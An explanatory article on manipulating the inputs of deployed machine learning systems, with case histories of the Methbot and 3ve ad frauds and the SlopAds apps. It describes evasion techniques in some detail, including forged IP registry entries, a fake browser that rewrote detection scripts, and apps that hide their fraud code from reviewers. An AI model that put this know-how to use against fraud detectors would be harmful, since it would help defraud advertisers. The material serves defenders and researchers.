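# Manipulating the live inputs of machine learning systems: ad fraud and other cases

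## How changing the input changes the decision

Input manipulation means changing the data that a machine learning model receives in order to change what it decides. A machine learning model is a program that has learned from past examples how to judge new ones, such as whether an email is spam or whether two photographs show the same face. A model is deployed once an organisation lets its outputs trigger real decisions, such as a payment or a login. Because the model's only information about each new case is the data it receives, anyone who controls some of that data has some control over the decision, without having to change the model itself.

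Manipulating a model's inputs is a practice older than the current generation of AI. NIST, the US standards institute, dates the first demonstrations to 2004, against the simple models in spam filters, in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025). Fraudsters have built businesses on the practice. Until 2016, the operators of Methbot sold video advertising that bots "watched" on web pages that did not exist. Researchers have given more attention to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often slightly, so that a model misjudges them. A typical one is a photograph with changes too small for a person to notice.

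### From event to action

When someone opens a news page on a phone and the page has a space for an ad, the company deciding whether to pay for the space learns of the visit only through a message filled in by software on the page and the phone. The message contains the page's address, the type of phone and the IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection). The company's system turns the message into features, which are measured properties of the input. These might include whether the IP address belongs to a home or a data centre, and how many requests came from it in the last hour. The model combines the features into a score, and a higher score means that the ad request is more likely to come from a bot. If the score is above a threshold the operator chose in advance, the system acts, in this case by refusing to pay.

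Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, write the last steps as a formula. With x for the features and f(x) for a score between 0 and 1, the decision is

F(x) = 1 if f(x) > 1/2, and 0 otherwise,

where 1 might stand for "fraud". The event appears nowhere in this formula. If a bot's request has the same x as a person's request, it gets the same score, however good the model is.

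Other systems take their input from a sensor. In *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018) describe how a self-driving car processes a road sign. A camera captures the sign as an image file, and preprocessing turns the file into a grid of numbers. The model then gives a probability for each kind of sign, which determines whether the car brakes. An outsider can interfere at any point before the model produces these probabilities. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on the preprocessing that turns one picture into another before the model receives it. The model labels the second picture correctly, so the system as a whole gives the wrong answer for the first.

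Production systems usually have more steps than either example. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Meta, describe Facebook's defence against spam as a funnel of four layers, all of which a spammer has to get past. The first three check whether an action is automated, whether the account obtained its permissions legitimately, and whether the account behaves as normal users do. The last examines the content of the post, and is the layer that most research papers attack. A separate response layer then decides whether to ban the user, remove the post, show a puzzle that is hard for bots, or wait.

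A system with more components also has more places to attack. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) had full access to deployed systems with millions of users, and they report in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* that the weaknesses were often in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes a related weakness in Gmail, where one model sorts attachments by file type and sends each to a specialised scanner. An attacker who misleads the sorting model gets the file sent to the wrong scanner, and so doesn't need to fool the right one.

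### Poisoning, break-ins and evasion

NIST classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with training data, for example by slipping thousands of bot visits labelled "human" into the records the operator will use to train its next model. Input manipulation happens after deployment, when the model is processing new data, as when a fraudster makes bot traffic look human. Stealing an administrator's password and editing the decision threshold is neither, and NIST leaves such attacks on the platform to ordinary cybersecurity.

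Manipulating live inputs can overlap with poisoning the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake pages that trick people into typing their passwords) that passes uncertain cases to human analysts and learns from their answers. An input made to mislead the current model may therefore end up in the training data for a later version.

Evasion is input manipulation that makes a harmful item pass a detector as harmless. Machine learning papers often use the word more loosely, for any error that an attacker causes at deployment. Apruzzese and colleagues want to keep the security meaning, but they treat evasion purely as a goal, which an attacker could also reach by poisoning. The first definition is narrower and more useful for discussing live inputs. It also distinguishes evasion from other input manipulation. For example, a loan applicant who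 changes her habits to raise a score has changed the input, but she has not gotten anything harmful past a detector.

### Three routes

An attacker can forge a report of an event that never happened or happened differently. Evtimov and colleagues give the example of a cloud service that judges images, where a customer who controls the pixels can replace the image with one unrelated to the scene. Forgery takes little effort and little knowledge of the model, since the attacker only has to know what an honest report looks like. The natural defence is a provenance check, which tests where an input came from rather than what it looks like.

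Altering what a sensor observes is usually harder. The sensor works properly, but the attacker changes the scene in front of it, for example with a sticker on a sign or a mask on a face. A provenance check doesn't help, because the camera really did record the scene. But Evtimov and colleagues point out that projecting fake objects takes a particular set-up or expensive equipment, and that designing a misleading patch takes detailed knowledge of the model. They also found that such objects cause the attacker's intended error in only some frames of a video, and a defender can treat this inconsistency as a warning.

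The remaining route is to add content that the model weighs. Spammers insert words that are typical of legitimate mail. In PDF files, as Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, note, an attacker cannot feasibly remove content but can add it. The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

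g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b.

Suppose b is 0, each "prize" in an email adds 3 to the score, each "meeting" subtracts 1, and the filter blocks any email that scores 0 or above. An email with one "prize" scores 3, so the filter blocks it. Adding four "meetings" lowers the score to −1, and the email gets through with "prize" still in it. Biggio and colleagues observe that a defender can stop an attack that barely crosses the threshold by moving the threshold slightly. A careful attacker would therefore add ten "meetings", for a score of −7.

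On any of these routes, the attacker is limited by what the attack needs to keep. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, use the example of a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector. The pirate can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers want the stream and will accept a bad picture as long as they can follow the fight. Malware has to keep working, but nobody cares how its code looks. Much research has nonetheless measured attacks by how small the change is. Gilmer and colleagues are right that this measure has little to do with most of the security problems it is meant to address.

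### What the attacker knows

An attacker with full knowledge has the model's design, its internal numbers and its training data, and can test changes on a private copy. Researchers often call this attacker "white-box" and one who knows little or nothing "black-box", though Apruzzese and colleagues found the terms used so inconsistently that they advise dropping them. Full knowledge does occur in practice. Google had published Gmail's sorting model as open-source software with the same internal numbers as the production version, so Nasr and colleagues could develop their attack on the public copy.

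An attacker with query-only knowledge can send inputs and observe the outputs, which can be enough to build a stand-in for the real model. In the procedure Biggio and colleagues describe, the attacker collects a set of similar items, submits them to the real model, trains a second model on its answers, and attacks the second model. This stand-in is unreliable where it was trained on few examples, so a low score there may be meaningless. Biggio and colleagues therefore have the attacker aim both for a low score and for resemblance to known legitimate items.

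Many real attackers cannot properly query the system they want to fool. A spammer whom Facebook blocks usually cannot tell which layer caught him. The maker of a phishing page can test it against a commercial detector only by buying the security product, visiting the page and waiting for it to appear on a blocklist. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about network intrusion detectors, which are not designed for outsiders to query. It also repeats an earlier finding that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients, which are calculated from a model's internals and show which change to the input would move the score most. That finding is weaker than it sounds because, as Apruzzese and colleagues concede, an evasive sample rarely reveals how its maker arrived at it.

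Attackers can also gain knowledge over time. An adaptive attacker knows or learns the defence and changes the attack to suit. Defences that look strong against a fixed attack often fail against an adaptive one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports breaking seven of nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year. Gilmer and colleagues attribute this pattern to who moves first. If attackers stick to one method, the defender can collect samples and train a model to recognise them. But attackers can look for whatever the model misses if the defender has to commit first. In a deployed system both sides keep changing their methods, so a test result soon goes out of date.

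### When an attempt pays

Most attackers in this field want money, and their decision comes down to a sum. An attempt pays when

p × G > C,

where p is the chance of success, G the gain from a success and C the cost of the change. Kireev and colleagues use a close relative of this rule. Their attacker can check beforehand whether an altered input will pass, so p drops out, and the attack goes ahead if gain minus cost exceeds a chosen margin. They add that an attacker can subtract the expected loss from getting caught.

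In an invented example, a fake ad view earns 1 cent if it passes as real, half of the fake views pass, and disguising each one costs 0.2 cents. Each request then earns 0.5 cents on average, for a profit of 0.3 cents. If the disguise software cost $30,000 to write, the fraudster breaks even after 10 million requests. Suppose the operator then adds a check that cuts the success rate to 15%. The average gain falls to 0.15 cents, which is less than the disguise costs, so the fraudster loses money on average at any volume.

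Measuring C is the hard part. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, has argued that finding an adversarial example costs much less than building a tool that produces varied attacks without a tell-tale pattern. Researchers often count queries instead, but Apruzzese and colleagues show that this can mislead, using data from a 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors. The winning pair used only 320 queries but submitted their last entry after 42 days, partly because they were waiting to see how their rivals did. A contestant working alone needed 608 queries and finished in 12 days.

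Defenders can use the same sum to set a target. Evtimov and colleagues borrow the idea of a "work factor" from older security research. Since nobody can make a system perfectly safe, defenders aim to make attacks cost more than they return. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers seldom succeed at the first attempt, even with full knowledge of the system, so locking out a user after several suspicious inputs is a cheap way to raise C. At Gmail, changing 13 bytes of a file misled the original sorting model in 90% of cases. Against the defended version, a well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed in 20%. The defence made attacks harder, but the number of bytes is only a rough measure of cost, and Nasr and colleagues admit that a malware author may be free to change a thousand.

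G also varies, so a fraudulent payment of $2,000 justifies more effort than one of $200. Kireev and colleagues found that defences treating all attacks as equally important can leave a model weaker against attackers who target valuable cases.

### The detector's side

The share of an operator's fraud flags that are wrong depends heavily on how rare attacks are. Suppose a detector receives 1,000,000 ad requests, of which 2%, or 20,000, come from bots. If it catches 90% of the bot requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it flags 18,000 requests from bots and 9,800 from people. Those 9,800 are false positives, or legitimate inputs wrongly flagged. They make up more than a third of all flags, despite the 1% error rate, because requests from people outnumber those from bots by 49 to 1.

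After the attackers adapt, the detector catches only half of the bots. It now flags 10,000 bots and the same 9,800 people, so nearly half of its flags are wrong, even though its error rate on people hasn't changed.

Suppose also that blocking a bot saves the operator one unit of money and blocking a person costs one. The operator could raise the threshold to flag only very suspicious requests. Suppose this higher threshold flags 0.2% of people and catches 45% of the bots before they adapt and 30% afterwards.

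| Setting | Bots caught | People flagged | Wrong flags | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, before adaptation | 18,000 | 9,800 | 35% | 8,200 |
| Loose, before adaptation | 9,000 | 1,960 | 18% | 7,040 |
| Strict, after adaptation | 10,000 | 9,800 | 49% | 200 |
| Loose, after adaptation | 6,000 | 1,960 | 25% | 4,040 |

The strict setting is better before the attackers adapt. Afterwards it is barely worth running, and a sensible operator loosens the threshold even though 14,000 of the 20,000 bots will then get through. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, especially the cost of wrongly blocking a person, but under any of them a strict setting is less useful when the detector catches fewer bots for the same number of false positives.

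Operators can also respond to middling scores with milder actions. Facebook, for example, may only lower the limit on how fast a suspicious account can act. The phishing detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied sent analysts 9,174 uncertain cases in July 2022, out of hundreds of thousands of inputs. But analysts cost money, and they cannot look at every ad request. If the operator loosens the threshold instead, attacks become more profitable again. In the example, a disguised bot's chance of passing rises from 50% to 70%, and the fraudster's profit per attempt rises from 0.3 cents to 0.5 cents.

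## Methbot: fake viewers on fake pages, 2014 to 2016

Methbot was an advertising fraud in which rented computers requested video ads for web pages that did not exist, then imitated people watching the ads. Aleksandr Zhukov, a Russian national, ran it from September 2014 to December 2016 behind a company called Media Methane. The company claimed to be an ad network, a firm that places other companies' ads on websites for a fee. White Ops, a New York company that sells protection against bots, made the fraud public in *The Methbot Operation* (2016) and estimated its takings at $3 million to $5 million a day. When a US court sentenced Zhukov in 2021, prosecutors put the total loss at just over $7 million.

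### The auction

Zhukov exploited programmatic advertising, the buying and selling of ad space by software, usually in an auction that runs while the page loads. An honest sale begins when someone opens a page that has space for an ad. The page's owner, called the publisher, normally leaves the selling to a supply-side platform (often called an exchange), a company that runs the auctions. The platform sends bidders a bid request, a message that offers one ad slot and describes the page, device and user. According to *A nickel tour of the ad fraud ecosystem*, by the White Ops researcher Ryan Castellucci, a bid request usually includes the visitor's IP address and location, the type of browser, the name of the website, the size of the slot, and demographic data from tracking companies.

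The bids come from demand-side platforms, companies whose software buys ad space for advertisers. The software has tens of milliseconds to work out whether to bid and how much. The winner's ad then loads in the visitor's browser, often with measurement scripts from verification companies. These small programs run on the visitor's own computer and test whether a person is using it and whether the ad appeared on the screen (known as viewability).

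Last, the demand-side platform pays the supply-side platform for each impression, or showing of an ad, and the supply-side platform passes the money through any ad networks to the publisher. Every company in the chain keeps a fee. Prices are usually quoted as a CPM, the price of one thousand impressions, so at a CPM of $13 one impression costs the advertiser 1.3 cents.

Software therefore decides whether to bid on each view and, afterwards, whether to count it. The bid depends on data from the seller's side, and the count depends on data from the viewer's computer. Many ad frauds fake only the viewers, as when the owner of a real website hires bots to visit it. Zhukov controlled both the pages and the viewers. Other ad networks supplied Media Methane with ad tags, code that requests an ad wherever it is placed, and expected the company to put them on publishers' websites. According to the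 U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2018), the company instead loaded the tags on fake pages that its own servers generated, and the same servers then simulated the visitors.

AdExchanger's *White Ops Blows The Lid Off A $1 Billion-Plus Russian Botnet* quotes the chief executive of White Ops, Michael Tiffany, on why buyers didn't question an obscure firm selling space on ESPN's website. Publishers had no system for authorising resellers online, so it looked normal for all sorts of third parties to offer space on famous sites. The lists of approved sellers that publishers now post came later.

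### The forged fields

To find sites that would bring in ad money, Zhukov searched online for the "top 10000 domains" (a domain is a site's name, such as espn.com) and sent a programmer lists of American sites to try. The servers then produced pages that were blank except for a video space, and gave a well-known site's name as each page's address. White Ops counted 250,267 of these page addresses under 6,111 domains.

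The group could declare the names of real sites, so it had no need to register domains or hack the sites. Press accounts often got this wrong. Engadget's *Large-scale ad fraud ring is stealing millions of dollars a day* (2016), for example, said that the group had registered over 6,000 fake domains. IAB's *Methbot, The Fight, The Future* explained that a proxy server, which relays web traffic, sent each request for a publisher's page to Methbot's own machines, so the publisher's server never received it. The IAB, the trade body for online advertising, warned buyers against hastily blocking the sites on White Ops' list, because a block would have hurt the publishers whose names Zhukov had used.

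The identifier for the business that gets paid was much harder to fake than other entries in the bid request, because a fraudster who used another business's identifier would send the money to that business. The IAB therefore told exchanges and buyers to search their logs for the accounts behind Methbot's traffic, as well as block its IP addresses.

Zhukov also had to hide where his computers were. Public registries record who holds each block of IP addresses, and detection companies use such records to tell home connections from data centres, where few people watch videos. Zhukov leased addresses and arranged false entries for them. Castellucci's slides reproduce eight entries for neighbouring blocks of 8,192 addresses each, in the names of Comcast, Time Warner, Verizon, AT&T, Cox, Charter, Cequel and CenturyLink. All eight appear in the registry for Africa, with the same administrator.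 A person reading the entries would find this odd for eight competing American companies, but a program that checked only the owner's name would not detect it.

In May 2016, one of the operators asked a leasing company to change the "usage type" of about 261,000 addresses from "commercial" or "datacenter" to internet provider. He also wanted the addresses spread over more cities, with fewer in small towns, in proportion to population. That last change wasn't needed to pass a check of any single address, so he was apparently preparing for a detector that analyzes the traffic as a whole.

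White Ops published a list of 571,904 IP addresses, which some later accounts have misreported as the number of bots. The evidence at trial showed just over 2,000 rented servers in Dallas and Amsterdam, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, in *Russian Cybercriminal Convicted of Defrauding American Companies of Millions of Dollars*. That is an average of about 286 listed addresses per server. The same office gave the number of leased addresses as more than 650,000 when it announced the conviction, and as more than 765,000 in *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison for Digital Advertising Fraud*.

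The imitation of a human viewer took longer to build. The Justice Department quotes messages about this work from the programmers' project management site. In October 2014, a month after the start, one member asked for research on making mouse movements and scrolling "more realistic/meaningful", and warned that the bots had to watch videos for 60 to 90 seconds because advertisers often refused to pay for less. In November, a programmer set the bots' clocks to New York time. An outside adviser, Sergey Ovsyannikov, pointed out that the browsers did not send the line that states a user's preferred language, which detection software might notice. A to-do list from June 2015 included fake Facebook logins for about 40% of the viewers.

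Some of the forgery was meant to raise the price of ads. Boing Boing's *Methbot* (2016) quotes White Ops' report on the bots' use of cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise returning visitors. The bots carried specially made cookies that gave each supposed person a lasting identity with traits that advertisers value. Advertisers pay a higher CPM for a precisely chosen audience, so these cookies misled the software that judged what a viewer was worth. They may also have helped fool the software that looked for bots.

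In August 2015, Zhukov announced that he would study the fraud filters of some American security companies. On 16 October 2016, after finding that one company's filter did not flag his traffic as fraudulent, he told a programmer that the scheme was "magnificent". He was an adaptive attacker who had two years to test one change after another.

### The home-made browser

Most ad bots use existing software. The simplest design Castellucci describes is a script of a few lines that requests whichever web address triggers a payment. More careful fraudsters use a website-testing tool to control a real browser. Writing a new browser takes the most work, and Castellucci had not expected anyone to try it until White Ops found that Methbot's programmers had. Castellucci told Krebs on Security (2016), a security news site, that the custom browser let the operators choose any of the information sent back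 to ad networks and detection companies.

A measurement script collects information about its surroundings by reading values that the browser supplies, such as the browser's name, its language and the size of its window. In a real browser, these values describe an actual window on a screen. Methbot's software ran on Node.js, a program that executes JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, without a browser, so there was no window or mouse. The operators wrote imitations of the missing parts, filled them with values they chose, and ran each measurement script inside the imitation. The scripts then read the browser's name as Chrome or Firefox and received invented mouse movements.

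Verification companies already had a test for such imitations. A script can request the source code of a JavaScript function. The result is a stock phrase if the function is built into a real browser, but an imitation can reveal the code that the fraudster wrote. Castellucci shows a script that picks an object at random and tries to print its code. Methbot's operators defeated the test by editing the script before they ran it. Their software replaced the commands that perform the test with calls to their own function, which could return a prepared text.

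They also wrote code specifically to evade White Ops. The company's script loaded a small file for Flash, a plug-in that many websites then used for video. Methbot's browser recognised the file by name and, instead of fetching it, supplied an empty file with a message that the download had succeeded, so the test inside the real file never ran.

The imitation had mistakes. Browsers give their code name as "Mozilla" for historical reasons, but Methbot's fake browsers gave "Mozzila". The file name of its fake Flash plug-in for Windows ended in a stray space. Browsers send headers, which are lines of technical information, with each page request, and Methbot's custom code put a stray colon in the Cache-Control header. Castellucci also lists the misspelt header "Content-Suport" among the general signs of a bot.

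Mistakes like these are useful to a defender. An ordinary person's browser doesn't misspell "Mozilla", so a rule that looks for the exact error can flag Methbot's sessions with hardly any false positives, however lifelike the mouse movements are. But an attacker can correct the spelling in a minute once he learns of the mistake, so a rule against "Mozzila" was probably more useful while it was secret. White Ops first noticed Methbot in September 2015, when it was small, and followed it for over a year before publishing.

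Some of the registry entries also gave a Gmail contact address, and Krebs on Security traced the nickname in it to a programmer from St Petersburg. Two years later, a grand jury indicted a man with the same name, alleging that he was one of Zhukov's programmers.

### The size of the loss

White Ops calculated its estimate by multiplying traffic by price. It put Methbot's traffic at 200 million to 300 million impressions a day. AdFin, a company that analysed the advertising market, told White Ops that video ads on the imitated sites cost an average of $13.04 per thousand impressions, according to MarTech's *Methbot*. Those figures give $2.6 million to $3.9 million a day. Krebs on Security gives White Ops' upper figure as $5.2 million, which would require 400 million impressions a day at that price.

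Doubts arose within days. The IAB pointed out that the estimate measured what the impressions would be worth, and that exchanges might already have blocked some of the addresses, in which case nobody had been paid for those impressions. Tiffany himself contributed to the IAB's article. Several companies then searched their records for the listed addresses, and AdExchanger's *Exchanges Downplay Methbot's Impact, But The Fallout Will Extend Into 2017* collected the results. AppNexus had handled less than $500 of Methbot's business, and Index Exchange found 14 impressions in its December logs, out of billions. DataXu, a demand-side platform, estimated its exposure at about $700 a day. AudienceScience, another buyer, found that $1.20 of every $10 million it spent had gone to Methbot's addresses (McEleny, 2017, *AudienceScience says it gave $1.20 in every $10m of media spend*). From figures like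 these, people in the trade made a rough estimate of $25,000 to $250,000 a day.

All these companies had reason to understate their part in the fraud, and those with the most to hide could stay silent. Andrew Casale, who ran Index Exchange, noted that several well-known exchanges had not commented. But the operators' books, which prosecutors later obtained, support the lower estimate. On one day in October 2016, according to the Justice Department, Methbot sent more than 442 million bid requests and recorded more than 16 million impressions, for which the operators earned more than $56,000.

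| Source | What the figure measures | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| White Ops | Market value of 200–300 million impressions a day | $3–5 million a day |
| AdExchanger | Rough estimate from people in the trade | $25,000–250,000 a day |
| U.S. Department of Justice | Operators' recorded revenue, one day in October 2016 | $56,000 |
| U.S. Attorney's Office | Payments by the victims, whole scheme | Over $7 million in all |

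The prosecutors' total is very hard to reconcile with the first row. At a CPM of $13.04, $7 million buys about 537 million impressions. Methbot would have produced that many in under two days at the claimed peak of 300 million a day, but the scheme lasted more than two years.

The figures for the October day show where the estimate went wrong. Only about one bid request in 28 led to an impression. The day's 16 million impressions were between a nineteenth and a twelfth of White Ops' daily number. They earned the operators about $3.50 per thousand, roughly a quarter of the price White Ops assumed. Part of the difference in price is due to fees that other companies took along the way, so advertisers paid more than $3.50. One day may not be typical. But in December 2016, when Zhukov was trying to impress a possible business partner and had little reason to understate his volume, he offered 20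 million to 50 million impressions a day, still far below White Ops' number.

White Ops' sharpest critic was Jason Shaw, who headed the fraud laboratory at a competitor, Integral Ad Science. Shaw wrote that Methbot's addresses accounted for less than 0.03% of the billions of impressions his company measured each day. He also saw that Methbot offered far more ad slots than anyone bought, and his company had measured none of Methbot's impressions as in view. He thought the operators' tampering with other companies' scripts had backfired, exposing the bots even as they simulated mouse movements.

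The two companies also disagreed about how sophisticated Methbot was. White Ops called it the most advanced operation of its kind, and its researchers described how the bots faked viewability. Shaw called it a "low tech implementation" whose one interesting feature was the forged registrations. Both could be right about viewability, because code that fooled one company's script might have broken another's. Shaw said the operators had probably recovered what they spent on addresses but doubted that they had taken a billion dollars, and the October figures and the court case favour his view.

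Mike Zaneis, who led the industry's anti-fraud body, the Trustworthy Accountability Group, was blunter: "It was not millions of dollars a day, Not a chance." *Was Methbot's Financial Impact Grossly Exaggerated?* (Zac, 2017), a post on the blog of another rival, Protected Media, repeated the remark. Zaneis's judgement counts for more than the vendors' because his group had worked with White Ops on the response to Methbot.

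Tiffany replied that such arguments missed the point. He said that payments in the ad trade go out long after the impressions, so a fast response could stop money that had not yet been paid, and that White Ops had given everyone the data to measure their own exposure. Both points were reasonable. Without the list of addresses, none of the companies above could have checked its logs, and late payment may explain some of the difference between what Methbot sold in its last weeks and what it received. But neither point supports White Ops's announcement that the operators were taking millions a day.

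The $7 million is better read as a minimum. The judge used a loss of $7.6 million at sentencing, based on Google's calculation of what advertisers had paid for traffic at the Methbot addresses. That calculation may omit purchases that Google had no record of. The law required only a reasonable estimate of the loss.

Even the smaller sum made the fraud profitable. White Ops estimated the running costs at more than $200,000 a month, or about $6,700 a day, and the operators earned more than eight times that on the October day. Each bid request brought in only about a hundredth of a cent, but sending one cost almost nothing, so the operators could profit even if most requests failed. Zhukov kept 75% of the proceeds, more than $4.8 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office.

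### Which defences failed

The limited public evidence shows that forged data led automated systems to buy and pay for ads, but it rarely shows what kind of system made the mistake.

Block lists of data-centre addresses are one of the oldest checks for bots, and Methbot's operators used false registrations to try to stay off them. Ashley Ashford of Telemetry, which audited ad traffic, told AdExchanger that her company had filtered Methbot anyway since at least April 2016. She said Telemetry had sent the addresses every day to a major exchange where much of the traffic was for sale, and the exchange had replied that it couldn't block on IP addresses. If her account is accurate, the exchange had correct warnings for months and did not act on them. Exchanges earn a fee on every sale, so they had little to gain from blocking the traffic.

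Fixed rules had mixed results. The misspelt browser name and the stray colon were enough for White Ops to recognise the bots. But in October 2016 Zhukov told a colleague privately that his traffic passed the filter of at least one American security company, and that December he advertised that it could pass the filters of several. The remark is better evidence than the advertisement, which was a sales claim, because he had no need to persuade the colleague.

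It is unclear whether Methbot fooled any machine learning model. Shaw wrote that his company's "models" had detected and stopped the traffic, but he did not describe them, and he checked only after White Ops had published its list. The indictment and the appeal ruling do not explain how any filter worked. The software that bid on Methbot's slots may well have used learned models to set its prices, and if so, the forged pages and cookies misled those models, but none of the evidence confirms this. Methbot's unsold slots do not necessarily mean that anyone had spotted a bot, because most slots in these auctions go unsold, as Shaw noted.

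The distinction made little difference to Zhukov, because rules, lists and learned models all work only from the data they receive, and he wrote most of that data.

### The trial

The operators began to delete evidence when White Ops' report came out. The Justice Department says they erased all their messages from the project management site, along with more than 26,000 emails from an account they had used to register addresses. One programmer deleted more than 96,000 of his own emails. Bulgarian authorities arrested Zhukov in November 2018, and he arrived in the United States the following January. The grand jury had charged eight men over Methbot and a related scheme. When the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York announced the charges in *Two International Cybercriminal Rings Dismantled and Eight Defendants Indicted*, police had arrested three of the men and the other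 five were at large.

After delays largely due to the pandemic, a jury in Brooklyn convicted Zhukov in May 2021 of wire fraud, money laundering and conspiracy to commit each. In November the judge, Eric Komitee, sentenced him to ten years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $3,827,493. The evidence included White Ops' list of IP addresses, but not its report. An FBI computer scientist had found matching addresses on Zhukov's drive. A White Ops manager testified that each address on the list had produced bot-like signals, and explained how these differed from a person's in mouse movements, plug-ins, time of day and other respects. Witnesses from Google and three other companies that measure ad traffic also testified.

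Zhukov appealed, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the judgment on 26 April 2023 (*United States v. Zhukov*). He had argued, among other things, that the loss figure was too high because IP addresses can be faked and some addresses on the list were not linked to him. The judges found that the trial evidence tied the addresses to his operation, and that Google's witness had found the traffic consistent enough to come from a single source. Zhukov also claimed that some customers had knowingly bought bot traffic, for example to improve their websites' ratings. Komitee had not believed him, and the appeal judges found no convincing evidence for it.

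Ovsyannikov, the adviser who noticed the missing language setting, had also been a Methbot customer. Prosecutors alleged that by December 2015 he was running his own fraud on hacked computers, many of which were in people's homes and so already had residential IP addresses.

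## Ad fraud after Methbot: infected devices and misled bidding software

Ovsyannikov's new fraud was one part of 3ve (pronounced "Eve"), a set of connected ad frauds that ended in late 2018. Like Methbot, 3ve sold ads on counterfeit pages of well-known sites and supplied its own viewers, but Ovsyannikov used hacked home computers, which needed no forged registry entries. He had started using them a year before White Ops published Methbot's addresses, so he was not reacting to that list. However, block lists of data-centre addresses were already common, and according to *The Hunt for 3ve* (Google and White Ops, 2018), 3ve grew to billions of bid requests a day in 2017, after Methbot was exposed.

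### Borrowed addresses

Google and White Ops found three operations inside 3ve, each with its own supply of addresses.

| Operation | Where the browsers ran | Addresses that buyers saw | Number at one time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3ve.1 | Data centres | Hijacked corporate addresses, plus some infected computers | 200,000–500,000 hijacked addresses, under 5,000 infections |
| 3ve.2 | Infected home and office computers | The computers' own | About 700,000 |
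| 3ve.3 | Data centres | Those of other data centres | 15,000–20,000 |

Ovsyannikov's scheme was part of 3ve.2. It ran on Kovter, malicious software that people installed because it looked like an update for Chrome, Firefox or Flash. Kovter opened a browser in a hidden window, loaded the counterfeit pages, moved a simulated mouse and played the ads. It kept White Ops' measurement script from loading. It also blocked scripts that mine cryptocurrency, because a hot, noisy computer might have made its owner suspicious.

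The hijackers behind 3ve.1 exploited the way networks on the internet find each other. Each network announces which IP addresses it carries, and other networks mostly accept these announcements without checking them. In March 2017, the hijackers revived the identities of defunct networks and announced unused addresses under them. Defenders blocked these, so at the end of the year the hijackers began to impersonate networks that were still in use. Blocking everything under such a network's name would then have blocked its real customers too. The change therefore raised the number of false positives from a simple block, though it did not make the bots look more human.

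According to the U.S. Department of Justice, software used by Ovsyannikov's group also checked more than 9.7 million IP addresses over about four months to see whether security companies had already flagged them for ad fraud. He warned colleagues not to send a flagged bot's traffic to exchanges that relied on the company that had flagged it. The bot could presumably still earn money at an exchange that used a different company.

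Block lists also went out of date quickly. Google and White Ops found that about a third of Kovter's addresses changed every four weeks, partly because internet providers routinely reassign them. An old entry might therefore miss the infected computer and block another customer's.

### Counting 3ve and shutting it down

Official accounts disagree about the number of infected computers. The U.S. Department of Justice says more than 1.7 million were infected at one time. *3ve*, a technical alert from DHS and the FBI, uses the same number for IP addresses counted over ten days. One computer can use several addresses in that period, and the 3ve operation also used addresses that didn't belong to infected computers. The 700,000 reported by Google and White Ops is the safer figure for infected computers active at one time.

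Google and White Ops estimated that at its peak 3ve produced between 3 billion bid requests a day, the number a single buying platform may have received, and more than 12 billion across the whole supply chain. They warned that growth in requests did not necessarily mean growth in sales. The revenue is better documented. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Ovsyannikov's group took in more than $29 million from January 2016 to May 2017. That averages about $56,000 a day over 17 months, which matches Methbot's revenue on the one October day in the indictment. The group's total was about four times what Methbot's victims are known to have paid.

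Google and White Ops spent months studying 3ve in secret with other technology and security companies. They decided not to publish a list of addresses, because the operators would have replaced them. Infected computers are hard to block one by one, but they get their instructions from far fewer servers. Malaysian police arrested Ovsyannikov in October 2018. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, the FBI then took control of 31 internet domains, redirected their traffic, and obtained warrants to search 89 servers. Bid requests from 3ve.2 fell almost to zero within 18 hours of the start of the operation.

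Ovsyannikov and another member of the group, Yevgeniy Timchenko, pleaded guilty. The third man charged over the scheme, Aleksandr Isaev, was still at large in May 2022. That month, the same office announced in *United States Recovers Over $15 Million from Swiss Bank Accounts* that Switzerland had handed over $15.1 million of the proceeds.

### Apps that cheat only on some phones

The operators of the SlopAds ad fraud scheme put their apps on people's phones through Google's official app store. The *Satori Threat Intelligence Alert* (2025) from HUMAN Security, formerly White Ops, describes 224 apps that were downloaded more than 38 million times and produced 2.3 billion bid requests a day at their peak.

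The operators advertised their own apps, and each app first checked how it had reached the phone. Ordinary app makers do this too, using services that record which ad led to which download, to learn which ads are worth paying for. If the phone's owner had found the app in the store on their own, it worked as described and did nothing else. If the owner had come through one of the operators' ads, the app contacted their server and received four image files with pieces of a program hidden inside. The app assembled the pieces into the software that ran the fraud. This software opened invisible browser windows, visited game and news sites that the operators owned, and loaded and clicked on ads there.

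A reviewer normally finds the app in the store and installs it. That counts as an unaided download, so the reviewer sees a harmless app however long the test lasts. So does an investigator who follows up a complaint by installing a fresh copy. Reading the code of the store's copy doesn't reveal the fraud program either, because the program arrives later. A reviewer who came through the right ad would still have faced checks for debugging tools, emulators (software that imitates a phone on a computer) and signs that someone had removed the phone's built-in restrictions. These are common in security laboratories and rare among ordinary users.

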